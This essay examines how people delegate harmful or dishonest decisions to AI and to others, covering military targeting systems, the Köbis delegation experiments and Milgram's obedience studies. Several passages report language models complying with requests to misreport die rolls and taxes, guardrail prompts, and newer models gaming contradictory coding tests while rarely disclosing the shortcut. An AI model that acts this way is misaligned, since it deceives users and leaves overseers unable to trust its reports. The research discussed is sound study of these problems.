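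Moral disengagement is a more plausible explanation of decisions higher up. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut the staff who worked to prevent civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Erfan writes that Centcom's team fell from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site in Minab. When an organisation removes the people who look for civilian harm, its commanders learn of less of it and can ignore the consequences without effort. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks that leaders confused the number of targets struck with progress towards victory. If so, the count of 13,000 targets serves as a moral justification, because each strike seems to bring the end of the war closer. But Hegseth may sincerely have thought the civilian harm offices were useless, and there is no public evidence about what he or other leaders felt.

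A mistaken belief does not necessarily excuse the staff either. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a second strike the same day. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness or intent.

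### When the comparison is true

Defenders of these systems can reply that people make terrible targeting mistakes too. The crew of the USS Vincennes killed 290 people after mistaking a climbing airliner for a descending fighter, although their combat system had correctly recorded its climb and its civilian transponder code. If a machine makes fewer errors, refusing to use it will lead to more deaths, so an officer who cites its lower error rate is giving a good reason for relying on it. Bandura lists advantageous comparison among the ways people silence their conscience, but conscientious people also compare their options when deciding what to do.

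So we can't tell from the words "the system errs less than people do" whether someone is reasoning or making excuses. A better test is whether the speaker would act differently if the comparison turned out to be false. If so, the comparison is a reason, even if it is mistaken; otherwise it is an excuse, even if it is true. Nobody can directly observe what the speaker would do, but four things provide evidence of it.

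The case for a machine depends partly on what it is compared with. The Israeli officer compared Lavender with a grieving soldier, and the machine may well make better judgments than that soldier. But the army could also have compared it with a trained analyst who had an hour for each file. Someone who picks the worst available human as the standard has probably already decided in favor of the machine.

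The comparison also has to measure the harm in question. Suppose analysts select 100 targets a month and misidentify 20 per cent of them, while a faster system selects 1,000 and misidentifies 10 per cent. The system halves the error rate but makes 100 mistakes instead of 20. Lavender's users reportedly relied on a sample check that found it right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. The figure also leaves out the civilians who died beside correctly identified men. With a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike, even a system that identified every target correctly could kill far more bystanders than targets.

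*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 attack in Syria that illustrates the same problem. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, an early version of Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor says he and two other farm workers were on their way home from an olive press. The other two died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven's better performance at finding vehicles led to the deaths of two farm workers.

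Someone must also count the results. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine made the decision, the greatest danger is that nobody checks afterwards. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in civilian deaths that his headline reports doesn't prove that Maven made things worse, since wars become more or less intense for other reasons. But without a proper count, Maven's defenders can't know that it made things better either. A military that cuts the staff who would do the counting, and keeps its one major investigation secret for months, is in a poor position to justify Maven by claiming better results.

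After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, which could refer anomalies to a person. Such checks might well catch errors that tired people miss. If Centcom measured mistakes with and without the checks, published the results and stopped using whichever approach did worse, its officers could honestly cite the comparison.

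Finally, an average can't answer a doubt about the case at hand. Suppose nine in ten of a system's recommended sites really are military. An officer notices playground markings, which appear at 5 per cent of the military sites and at half of the sites that the system has listed by mistake. The probability that this one is military is then

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.47

The system is still right 90 per cent of the time, but this target is now slightly more likely than not to be a mistake. An officer who approves it and cites the 90 per cent is using a true figure as an excuse. But he can notice the markings only if he has a recent picture and time to look at it.

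## Giving an AI vague goals to avoid asking for wrongdoing

People other than the officer in that example decided what the system should look for. Those who set a system's goal can avoid self-condemnation in a different way, by asking for a result and leaving the method to the machine. Suppose a manager at the insurer tells the software firm to bring the average clinic stay down to 17 days. If the model meets the target by recommending denials that send home patients who can't climb their stairs, the manager gets his savings and can truthfully say that he never ordered those denials.

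The rule B > r(1 − p)H also applies to the manager, if p is how likely he thinks the machine is to reach the goal by acceptable means. He can keep p high by not asking how it works. If he had written "deny patients who still need care", p would be zero. A vague goal may also lower r, since he can regard the method as the machine's choice.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a ride-sharing algorithm, set to maximise profit, that prompted drivers to relocate, creating an artificial shortage that raised fares. The paper reports 13 experiments testing whether people request more dishonesty from a machine when they don't have to spell it out, and whether machines comply.

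### Rules, examples and a dial

The first experiments used a standard test of cheating. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid the maximum of 60.

One group of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report the rolls for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

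| Method | What participants did | Honest | Honest if choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | Reported each roll themselves | About 95% | – |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% | Almost 0% |
| Training data | Picked example reports that were honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% | 33% |
| Goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% | 14% |

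In a second experiment, 801 people could choose between using the program and reporting the rolls themselves. About half used the program, whichever kind of instruction it took, and they were about as dishonest as those who had no choice.

The last column of the table follows from how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings was honest, so a participant who set it without looking would count as dishonest six times out of seven. The figure of 12 to 16 per cent is therefore not enough to establish how many people meant to cheat. But many clearly did. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in this group cheated as much as possible. That is at least 28 per cent of the group, about twice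 what chance would produce. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

Köbis and colleagues think the dial and the training data made cheating easier because they gave participants plausible deniability. That deniability was weak, because there is no honest way to earn more from a die roll, so anyone who asked for profit was asking for false reports. Most of a separate group of participants correctly predicted what a program trained on each set of examples would do. The vague instructions misled few people, but they spared everyone from having to state the lie. The insurer's manager can deny wrongdoing more plausibly, because clinics can shorten some stays honestly, for example with better physiotherapy.

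The dial's wording also differed from that of the written rules. "Maximize profit" is a euphemism for lying about dice rolls, and offering it as an ordinary setting may suggest that the experimenters don't mind the lying. The researchers got similar results with labels from "not prioritize profit at all" to "fully prioritize profit", but those are just as mild. Testing a dial that runs from "always report the true roll" to "always report a six" would show how much of the effect comes from euphemism.

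A quarter of the people who wrote rules cheated, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Vagueness can't explain this, since these people had to state each false number. Perhaps writing a dishonest rule once is easier than entering one false report after another.

The researchers connect their results to moral disengagement, but their evidence for what participants felt is weak. They asked about guilt, responsibility and other moral emotions, and found no clear pattern in the answers. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan says that participants were aware of their moral responsibility and that delegation made it easier to ignore. This is close to Bandura's idea that people can hold moral standards without applying them. But her claim is based on what participants did, and they would have behaved the same way if they simply thought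 25 cents of a research budget didn't matter.

### Requests in ordinary language

People usually instruct today's AI systems in sentences, as they would a colleague. This let Köbis and colleagues compare requests to a machine with requests to a person. They had 390 participants write instructions for both. The participants classified a quarter of the instructions as requests to cheat, about the same share as among the people who wrote rules. The study found no clear sign that participants asked for more cheating from the machine than from the person.

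In a second task, 695 people earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings, with a 35 per cent tax going to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a person to declare 85.0 per cent. The gap is statistically significant but small, and independent readers saw no difference in dishonesty between the instructions for machines and those for people.

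How people instruct an agent seems to matter much more than whether it is a machine. When they have to put a request into words, they ask software for about as much cheating as they ask of a stranger. The very high rates of cheating occurred when people instructed the machine through training data or the dial.

Much larger differences appeared when the agents carried out the instructions. The researchers recruited 975 people as agents for the die rolls and 869 for the tax task, and paid them a bonus for doing what the writer intended. The agents did not know whether an instruction was meant for a person or a machine. The table shows how they responded to requests to cheat as much as possible. The full-compliance figures come from the press release, and the rest from a working paper by Köbis and colleagues.

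| Response to a request for full cheating | Human agents | Machine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls: cheated fully | 42% | 93% |
| Tax: cheated fully | 26% | 61% |
| Tax: cheated partly | 39% | 4% |
| Tax: declared everything | 35% | 35% |

In the tax task, people and machines refused outright equally often, by declaring the whole income. But many people who were told to declare nothing compromised by declaring part of it, which machines rarely did.

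People can also get dishonesty without giving any instruction, by choosing an agent with a record of it. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how human and machine agents had reported die rolls in the past. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An insurer could do much the same by buying whichever model predicts the shortest stays.

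Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating led to more prosocial behavior in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. A participant who gives too little in such a game may lose along with everyone else, whereas one who misreports a die roll loses nothing.

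### Guardrails and newer models

Köbis and colleagues tested whether a short warning, or guardrail, would stop language models from carrying out requests for full cheating. They used GPT-4 (June 2023 version), GPT-4o (May 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and Llama 3.3, and ran the die-roll tests in December 2024 and January 2025. Without a warning, Llama complied with 79 per cent of the die-roll requests, and the other three models each complied with 98 per cent.

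The researchers used warnings of three strengths. The mildest said that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. A more specific one said that inaccurate reporting of the die roll is dishonest, and the strongest prohibited misreporting "under any circumstances". The researchers placed each warning either in the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a company gives the model, or at the end of the user's request.

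GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with all six combinations. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the user's request ended with an outright prohibition. In the tax task, the milder warnings worked better at the end of the request, except with Llama, but the prohibition was again the most effective. The researchers suspect that developers had trained the newer models more heavily to please users.

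Adding explicit prohibitions to an AI's instructions is awkward in practice. A user who wants a false tax return won't forbid one, so the company that supplies the model would have to add the prohibition automatically and foresee each kind of cheating. An insurer could prohibit "denials of necessary care", but someone would still have to define "necessary".

All four models are now old, and later ones behave very differently from one another. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and reported the contradiction in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent.

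Anthropic's models changed abruptly. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compared 44 model versions in a similar way, found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80 per cent of its attempts, while Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in 1.7 per cent.

Neither study repeated the die-roll or tax requests or otherwise asked the models to cheat, so we can't tell from the results whether Claude Opus 5.5 would file a false tax return for a user who wanted one. The results are closer to the manager's case, in which someone sets a target and the machine finds an improper way to meet it. When the three cheating models took a shortcut, they clearly explained the conflict to the user only 27 per cent of the time, so a manager who preferred not to know would usually not find out, although with the newest Claude models he probably would.

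### Handing over the choice

A machine did the reporting in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, but AI had a much smaller role in Stephan Tontrup and Christopher Sprigman's money experiment, from *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could have ChatGPT tell the recipient the code needed to collect the payment. This made the experiment take much longer, yet about 35 per cent of participants chose it, and they gave the recipient significantly less.

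A control group followed the same procedure with a plain computer program instead of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of handing responsibility to an AI from that of merely having software between giver and recipient. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that the AI made it morally easier for people to be selfish because they saw it as able to bear responsibility.

Prosocial participants involved ChatGPT more often, and they would ordinarily have given more. So the smaller gifts can't easily be explained by generally selfish people choosing to use ChatGPT.

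People can want a machine to decide even when they have no money to gain. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked 5,639 participants in two studies to choose between a donation that would pay for a mosquito net for one child and one that would pay for vitamin A supplements for seven. Both reduce the risk that young children die. Participants gained nothing from either option, and in most versions the researchers actually made the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group, and they would not learn what the delegate chose.

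In the first study, 17 per cent handed the choice to the AI and 7 per cent to a person. In the second, which had larger samples from Germany and the United States, 28 per cent handed it to the AI and 18 per cent to a person. People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI, though they may have delegated because they already felt less responsible.

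The second study also varied whether the donation was real or hypothetical. When it was real, delegation to the AI rose from 26 to 30 per cent and delegation to a person fell from 21 to 16 per cent. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such decisions higher when the donation was real (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI 2.47 either way.

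This is good evidence that trust in a machine can be an excuse. Participants received no information about how the AI worked, and those who faced a real decision were chosen at random, so their higher rating must come from the situation rather than from better information. The most likely reason is that people think better of a machine when it could relieve them of a real burden. However, the difference is small, and the average rating stayed below the middle of the scale.

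People's stated reasons for delegating to an AI are also harder to believe. In the first study, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and only 19 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4 per cent said the person would decide better, and 44 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. People may trust AI more than a stranger, but "it knows better" is also a more flattering reason than "I didn't want to decide", and people can give it only when the delegate might plausibly know better.

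Participants who found the decision hard delegated more often. In the second study, 41 per cent of those who called it very difficult delegated, compared with 17 per cent of those who called it very easy. This fits Krügel and colleagues' suggestion that people use a machine's moral advice as an easy way to escape a dilemma.

### Operators who did not set the goal

Unlike most of these participants, the claims reviewer did not choose the 17-day target, and the savings go to her employer. She is most like the human agents who carried out someone else's instruction in the study by Köbis and colleagues. More than half of those agents did not fully comply with a request for full cheating, although complying would have earned them a bonus.

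But those agents had read a request to cheat. On the reviewer's screen, the manager's target appears only as the word "deny" and a line about expected length of stay. Nobody wrote a dishonest instruction, so she has none to refuse. A vague goal may therefore protect the manager's conscience and also remove the explicit request that would have alerted the reviewer to the wrongdoing.

No experiment described here tests this whole chain. A researcher could have one person set the dial, let a program turn the setting into recommendations, and ask a second person to approve them. If approvals fell when the second person could see the dial, this would support not only making goals explicit but also showing them to operators.

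Advice to cheat is closer to what an operator receives, since it comes from another source and she decides whether to follow it. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 participants roll a die in private and paid them between £0.50 and £3 based on the result they reported. Most participants first read a short text that encouraged either honesty or lying. The texts were written by other people or by GPT-J, an open-source language model that the researchers had trained on the human texts.

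| Advice (source not disclosed) | Average report |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| Honest, from AI | 4.00 |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 |
| Dishonest, from AI | 4.59 |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 |

Honest reports would average 3.5, so people lied somewhat even without advice. Advice to lie made them lie more, but advice to be honest had no effect. As in the team's 2021 paper, telling people that an AI wrote the advice didn't reduce the lying, which suggests that rules relying on disclosure may not work well.

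Participants didn't blame the adviser much. On a scale from 0 (the participant was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was), they averaged about 28, with almost no difference between AI and human advisers. Those who assigned more responsibility to the adviser didn't tend to report higher numbers. People reported higher numbers if they thought lying was justifiable or common, and the dishonest advice made it seem more so. This looks more like moral justification than displacement of responsibility, although participants answered these questions after reporting their numbers and may have been defending what they had done.

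The reviewer might respond differently because accepting a denial only saves her time. She may also treat the recommendation as information about the patient, whereas the advice to lie carried no such information. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that an operator who follows bad advice holds the adviser responsible. Reminding the reviewer that the decision is hers would do little if she already knows that and thinks the denial is acceptable.

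### From small lies to serious harm

Köbis and colleagues point out that the die-roll test predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, so it is a reasonable guide to everyday dishonesty. But none of those behaviours involves killing or injuring anyone, and lying about a die roll seems very different from ending a patient's care.

Cheating in the tax task did slight harm, because every undeclared dollar cost the Red Cross 35 cents. Participants strongly supported the charity, yet 22 per cent of their instructions were requests for full or partial cheating, only slightly less than in the die-roll task. Human and machine agents both complied with full-cheating requests less often than in the die-roll task. Hüholt and Szech's donation choice had higher stakes, but both options helped children, so people who delegated it were avoiding a hard decision without arranging any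 harm.

Under this rule, vagueness should work less well as the harm grows. Suppose the benefit B is 10 and the manager feels fully responsible (r = 1). If the harm H is 20, he will set the goal if he thinks the machine will more likely than not behave properly. If H is 1,000, he has to be more than 99 per cent sure, which is hard to believe of a system he has avoided examining. He would then have to check it, give up the goal or find some other way to feel less responsible. People don't calculate like this, and a manager who has never met a patient may greatly underestimate H.

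Experiments with real pain provide limited evidence about vague goals. In Caspar's experiment, participants acting as commanders ordered as many shocks through a robot as through a person, which agrees with the finding that people request about as much cheating from machines as from people. But the commanders had to order each shock explicitly. Letting them set a dial between "protect the other participant" and "maximise earnings" would be more informative, though an ethics committee might reasonably object.

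Even a manager with an active conscience has a reason to keep his goals vague, because other people will judge him more kindly. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking scenarios, observers blamed the user much less when he had only asked for money than when he had ordered the hacking. They also rated his ability to foresee the outcome much lower, at 42 compared with 81. They did not seem to blame him for not asking how the AI would get the money. The Robodebt commission, by contrast, faulted Scott Morrison for a question he had not asked, though he rejected the finding.

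## Why people obey harmful orders

Most of the human agents in the study by Köbis and colleagues did not fully carry out a request to cheat. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, had found far more compliance with a much worse request. In his best-known experiment, 26 of 40 people kept giving a stranger what appeared to be electric shocks, up to 450 volts, because a researcher told them to continue.

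Psychologists still disagree about why the participants obeyed. Some think they handed responsibility to the researcher, and others think they believed in his research. On the first view, a claims reviewer who ends a patient's care feels that the decision belongs to her employer. On the second, she thinks she is helping her employer do something worthwhile.

### Milgram's experiments

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Milgram invited members of the public in New Haven to take part in what he called a study of punishment and learning. Each participant acted as the "teacher" and tested a "learner" on pairs of words. The learner, a man who was supposedly another volunteer, sat in the next room, wired to a shock generator. He actually worked for Milgram and received no shocks. The generator had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, and the teacher had to press a switch after each wrong answer, moving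 up one each time.

In *Shock Treatment*, Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Kathryn Millard (2015) describe the version of Milgram's obedience experiment that became the standard baseline. At 150 volts the learner called out that his heart was starting to bother him and that he refused to go on. At 330 volts he screamed to be let out. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter politely asked him to go on. If he kept hesitating, the experimenter said that the experiment required him to continue, then that it was essential to continue, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on".

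In this version, 26 of the 40 participants went to 450 volts. Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) had already reported the same number for an earlier version in which the learner did not cry out. Psychiatrists who heard about the procedure had predicted that about one person in a thousand would go that far.

These numbers don't measure exactly how many people would harm a stranger. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often urged people on in ways the published procedure did not include, and some participants doubted that the shocks were real. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023) cites a re-analysis of Milgram's records in which the doubters gave stronger shocks on average than the believers, so some of those who went to 450 volts may have thought they weren't hurting anyone.

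### What made people more or less obedient

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry, 2014) combined the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 44 per cent did so, but the share varied enormously between versions.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another "teacher", an actor, presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
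| Standard baseline | 26 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and stays in contact by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

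The last row suggests the participants had no particular wish to hurt anyone. When nobody told them to increase the shocks, only one of 40 went to the maximum. Explicit direction from the experimenter was also the strongest predictor of obedience in the combined analysis. In the die-roll experiments, people cheated most when they could give a vague instruction, but they earned money by cheating. Milgram's participants gained nothing from a stronger shock, which may explain the difference.

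Milgram's participants obeyed less when they were closer to the learner, which fits Bandura's claim that people ignore harm more easily when they can't see the suffering. The claims reviewer is further from her patient than any participant was from the learner, since she can't hear the patient.

The result in the first row is the most worrying for organisations that divide up their work. Participants only read out the words while someone else gave the shocks, and nearly all of them continued to the end. But they also saw another apparent volunteer obeying, which may have made it seem normal to go on.

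Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann tested the division of labour more directly in an Australian experiment published in 1974. About half of the participants who passed on the experimenter's orders continued to the end, compared with just over a quarter of those who pressed the switch. This agrees with the brain-scanner experiment by Caspar and colleagues, in which people who relayed orders felt less responsible than those who gave them. UnitedHealth's care coordinators are in a similar position, since by the company's account they pass doubtful cases on to physicians.

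Milgram devised many of his experiment's versions as he went along, and none had more than 40 participants, so small differences between their results mean little. The large differences are harder to dismiss, and any explanation of obedience has to account for them.

### The agentic state

Milgram's own explanation was that people normally direct their own behaviour, but under an authority they may enter what he called the agentic state. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) quotes his description of a person who "defines himself as an instrument carrying out the wishes of others". Such a person concentrates on following instructions well and regards the consequences as the authority's concern.

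Milgram thought that being under authority changes a person's whole outlook. In the rule B > r(1 − p)H, this change would bring r, the share of the harm the person feels responsible for, close to zero. Milgram's view is close to Bandura's displacement of responsibility, but Bandura treats displacement as one of eight mechanisms, any of which may be involved.

Participants' behaviour towards the learner is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had become instruments of the experimenter. Many stressed the correct answer as they read out the options, kept the shocks as short as they could, or begged the experimenter to check on him. Those who stopped were most likely to do so at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be released.

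The prods are also a problem for Milgram's explanation. Only the fourth is plainly an order, and participants who heard it nearly always refused to continue. If they had seen themselves as the experimenter's instruments, a clear order should have worked best. The order was also the least effective prod in an experiment that Alexander Haslam, Reicher and Birney report in *Questioning authority*. Each prod went to a different group, so the order's failure there can't be due to people having already resisted the other three, as it could be in Milgram's study.

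In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend the theory of the agentic state. They argue that a polite request from an authority can work as a command, as it often does between a manager and an employee. They also note that the experimenter had promised participants they could leave at any time, so telling them they had no choice broke the agreement. This is a good explanation of why the fourth prod failed, but not of why an appeal to the needs of the experiment worked better than the other prods.

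Milgram also asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who had obeyed fully assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves, while those who had refused held themselves mainly responsible. Grzyb and Dolinski argue that people may blame themselves afterwards for an act that did not feel like their own at the time.

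### Killing beetles under instruction

Götz and colleagues studied feelings of responsibility in an experiment with live beetles. They told participants in Germany that the study was about "what destruction feels like" and asked them to grind up coffee beans and then seven beetles, one at a time, in an electric coffee grinder. A hidden compartment kept the beetles safe, but nobody in the second experiment suspected this. The experimenter gave one group only instructions, and reminded anyone in the other group who objected that the decision was theirs.

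| | Killed the beetles when instructed | Killed them when reminded of their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 22 of 23 | 7 of 22 |
| Experiment 2 | 22 of 31 | 11 of 30 |

In the second experiment, participants also ground up dead beetles. After each task, they rated how responsible they felt and how much they had contributed to the destruction. Those who had killed the live beetles gave higher ratings for that task than for grinding the beans or the dead beetles, and many gave the highest possible rating. The experimenter had told those who objected, "I am responsible", but they apparently still felt responsible themselves.

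The ratings count against the idea that obedient people see themselves as mere instruments. They are weaker evidence that orders don't change how responsible people feel. Killing an animal is more serious than grinding a coffee bean, so people could feel very responsible for killing one on orders and still feel less responsible than if it had been their own idea. The comparison between the two groups is more relevant to this question, and it showed no difference in responsibility. However, it included only 33 people who had killed the beetles, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

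Other experiments suggest that orders do reduce felt responsibility. *Obedience to authority reduces cognitive conflict before an action* (Caspar and Pech, 2024) cites earlier studies in which participants gave another person real, mildly painful shocks, sometimes by choice and sometimes under orders. When following orders, participants felt less responsible and perceived a longer delay between their action and its result (weaker "intentional binding"). The paper's own experiment collected usable brain recordings from 36 people. A brain rhythm that usually increases during difficult decisions was weaker before they obeyed than before they chose freely.

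Caspar and Pech conclude that orders reduce the conflict people experience before a harmful act. But people who are told which button to press have less to decide, whether or not the act is harmful, so the weaker brain rhythm recorded under orders may partly reflect an easier task.

These results are compatible if orders lower people's sense of responsibility without removing it. In Le and Caspar (2026), *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, 70 people received orders to give real shocks and obeyed most of them. On average, they rated their responsibility at 71 out of 100. This rating is not the same thing as r in the rule, but if r were 0.71, the claims reviewer in the first example would count the expected harm of 20 as about 14. That is more than the 10 she gains by complying, so she would still refuse, and something besides reduced responsibility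 would have to explain why she complied.

### Engaged followership

In *Working Toward the Experimenter*, Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012) propose that Milgram's participants were committed followers, an explanation they call engaged followership. On this view, people obey when they identify with the experimenter and the scientific community he represents. They refuse when they identify more with the learner, as a fellow member of the public. Identifying with someone here means seeing that person as part of one's own group and sharing the group's goals.

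Engaged followers know that they are causing harm, and may hate doing it, but think it serves a good cause. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, stress that authorities can present vicious acts as virtuous. In Bandura's terms, this is moral justification. It increases B, the benefit of complying, but does not change r, so an engaged follower can accept full responsibility and even be proud of what she does.

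Adolf Eichmann organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. The philosopher Hannah Arendt portrayed him as a bureaucrat who did not think about what he was doing, and Milgram drew on her portrait. But later biographers found that Eichmann was devoted to the Nazi cause. He challenged his superior Heinrich Himmler when Himmler wavered over deporting Jews from Hungary, which is hard to explain as blind obedience.

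Reicher and colleagues tested their idea by asking social psychologists and students to read descriptions of 15 versions of Milgram's experiment and estimate how much a participant would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in versions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter, and lower where they expected more with the learner. However, social psychologists generally know the results of Milgram's experiments, which may have influenced their estimates.

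Grzyb and Dolinski also point out that the expert raters expected participants in the standard baseline to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet most participants obeyed. This contradicts the claim that people obey whichever person they identify with more, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that obedience rises as identification shifts towards the experimenter, which is all that a correlation across versions can support.

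*Questioning authority* describes the experiment with separate prods, which supports followership more directly. Participants did a milder task online, choosing a negative word, such as "stupid" or "cruel", for each of 30 groups of people in photographs. The task became steadily more unpleasant because the photographs began with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with a family walking in a park. Participants continued longest when they read that the experiment required it. A request to help with shared work apparently persuaded them more than a command did.

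### What participants wrote afterwards

Milgram's archive at Yale contains participants' replies to a survey he mailed them after the experiments. Many wrote that they were glad to have contributed to important research. Milgram wondered in his notebooks whether "cooperation" was a better word than "obedience". Alexander Haslam and his co-authors treat this as evidence that the participants were engaged followers.

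But the participants answered weeks or months later, after Milgram had told them the study's real purpose and why it mattered. According to The Psychologist, this explanation may have influenced their answers. A man who has learned that he would have electrocuted a stranger has a strong motive to believe that he did it for science. The replies are good evidence of how people came to terms with what they had done, but the participants may have formed this belief after the act, as with the excuses in the questionnaires on moral disengagement.

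In their 2015 restaging, Alexander Haslam and colleagues measured identification soon after the event. They hired 14 professional actors, each of whom first developed a character with a film director. The actors knew that their characters had volunteered for a psychology experiment, but not what would happen in it. Each actor then went through one of five versions of Milgram's experiment on a replica of his set.

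All 14 actors went to at least 195 volts, and their average maximum was 301. Nine of the ten who heard the experimenter's fourth prod stopped at once. One of them replied, "Everybody's got a choice, mate." Afterwards the actors rated how much their characters had identified with the experimenter and with the learner. Those who had gone to higher voltages tended to report more identification with the experimenter relative to the learner (a correlation of 0.56).

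In the restaging, actors who identified more with the learner stopped earlier (−0.59). Those who identified more with the experimenter tended to go further, but this link was weaker and not statistically significant (0.36). The restaging is therefore better evidence that a bond with the victim leads people to stop than that commitment to the authority leads them to continue. Neither conclusion is secure, because the sample was 14 actors playing characters.

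### The standing of the science

If people obey for the sake of science, they should do more for research that seems more scientific. Birney and colleagues tested this with the photograph task. In their first study, they told 198 postgraduate students that either a neuroscience or a social science group was running the research. Those who thought it was neuroscience continued longer before pressing a "Stop Study" button, and the same happened in a second study.

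A third study, in late 2020, did not. Birney and colleagues suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic had raised the standing of social science by then, but they did not test this explanation. In a fourth study, people who considered the research more typical of science also found it more worthwhile and trusted the researchers more. Finding the research worthwhile and trusting the researchers were both associated with continuing for longer. The study measured everything at one time, so it can't show what caused what.

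Grzyb and Dolinski object that an earlier version of this task posed no moral dilemma, harmed nobody and put participants under no real pressure. The criticism is fair if the aim is to explain why people gave 450-volt shocks. It matters less for operators, because the claims reviewer, like the participants, sits alone at a screen and decides with a click.

Research closer to Milgram's procedure has not found that scientific prestige affects obedience. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) varied whether participants came to a university or another location and whether the study was supposedly scientific or for marketing. Like most recent versions, theirs ended at 150 volts. Neither change significantly affected obedience, which was close to Milgram's levels. Milgram also moved his experiment from Yale to a shabby office in the industrial city of Bridgeport,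 where 19 of 40 people obeyed fully, compared with 26 in the standard baseline. However, Nick Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting when they combined all the versions.

A supporter of engaged followership could answer that people can also identify with a marketing study, since employees sometimes care about their company's success. If so, engaged followership does not depend on a cause as noble as science, and researchers would need to measure what participants thought of the marketing study before attributing their obedience to identification with it.

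### Trusting the experimenter

In a 2017 analysis, Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz examined interviews that took place right after Milgram's sessions, before participants had much time to revise their accounts. Eleven of 46 participants volunteered that they had continued because the experiment was important. More often, participants indicated they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm.

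Haslam and Reicher give two replies in *A truth that does not always speak its name* (2018). First, the interviewer's questions put participants on the defensive by implying that they had behaved improperly, so they had little occasion to praise science. Second, trusting the experimenter can be a sign of identifying with him.

The first reply is reasonable, because immediate answers can be as self-serving as later ones. The second reply makes engaged followership harder to test. Patients trust surgeons and passengers trust pilots without feeling that they belong to the same group. If any trust in an authority counts as followership, almost everyone who obeys would be a follower.

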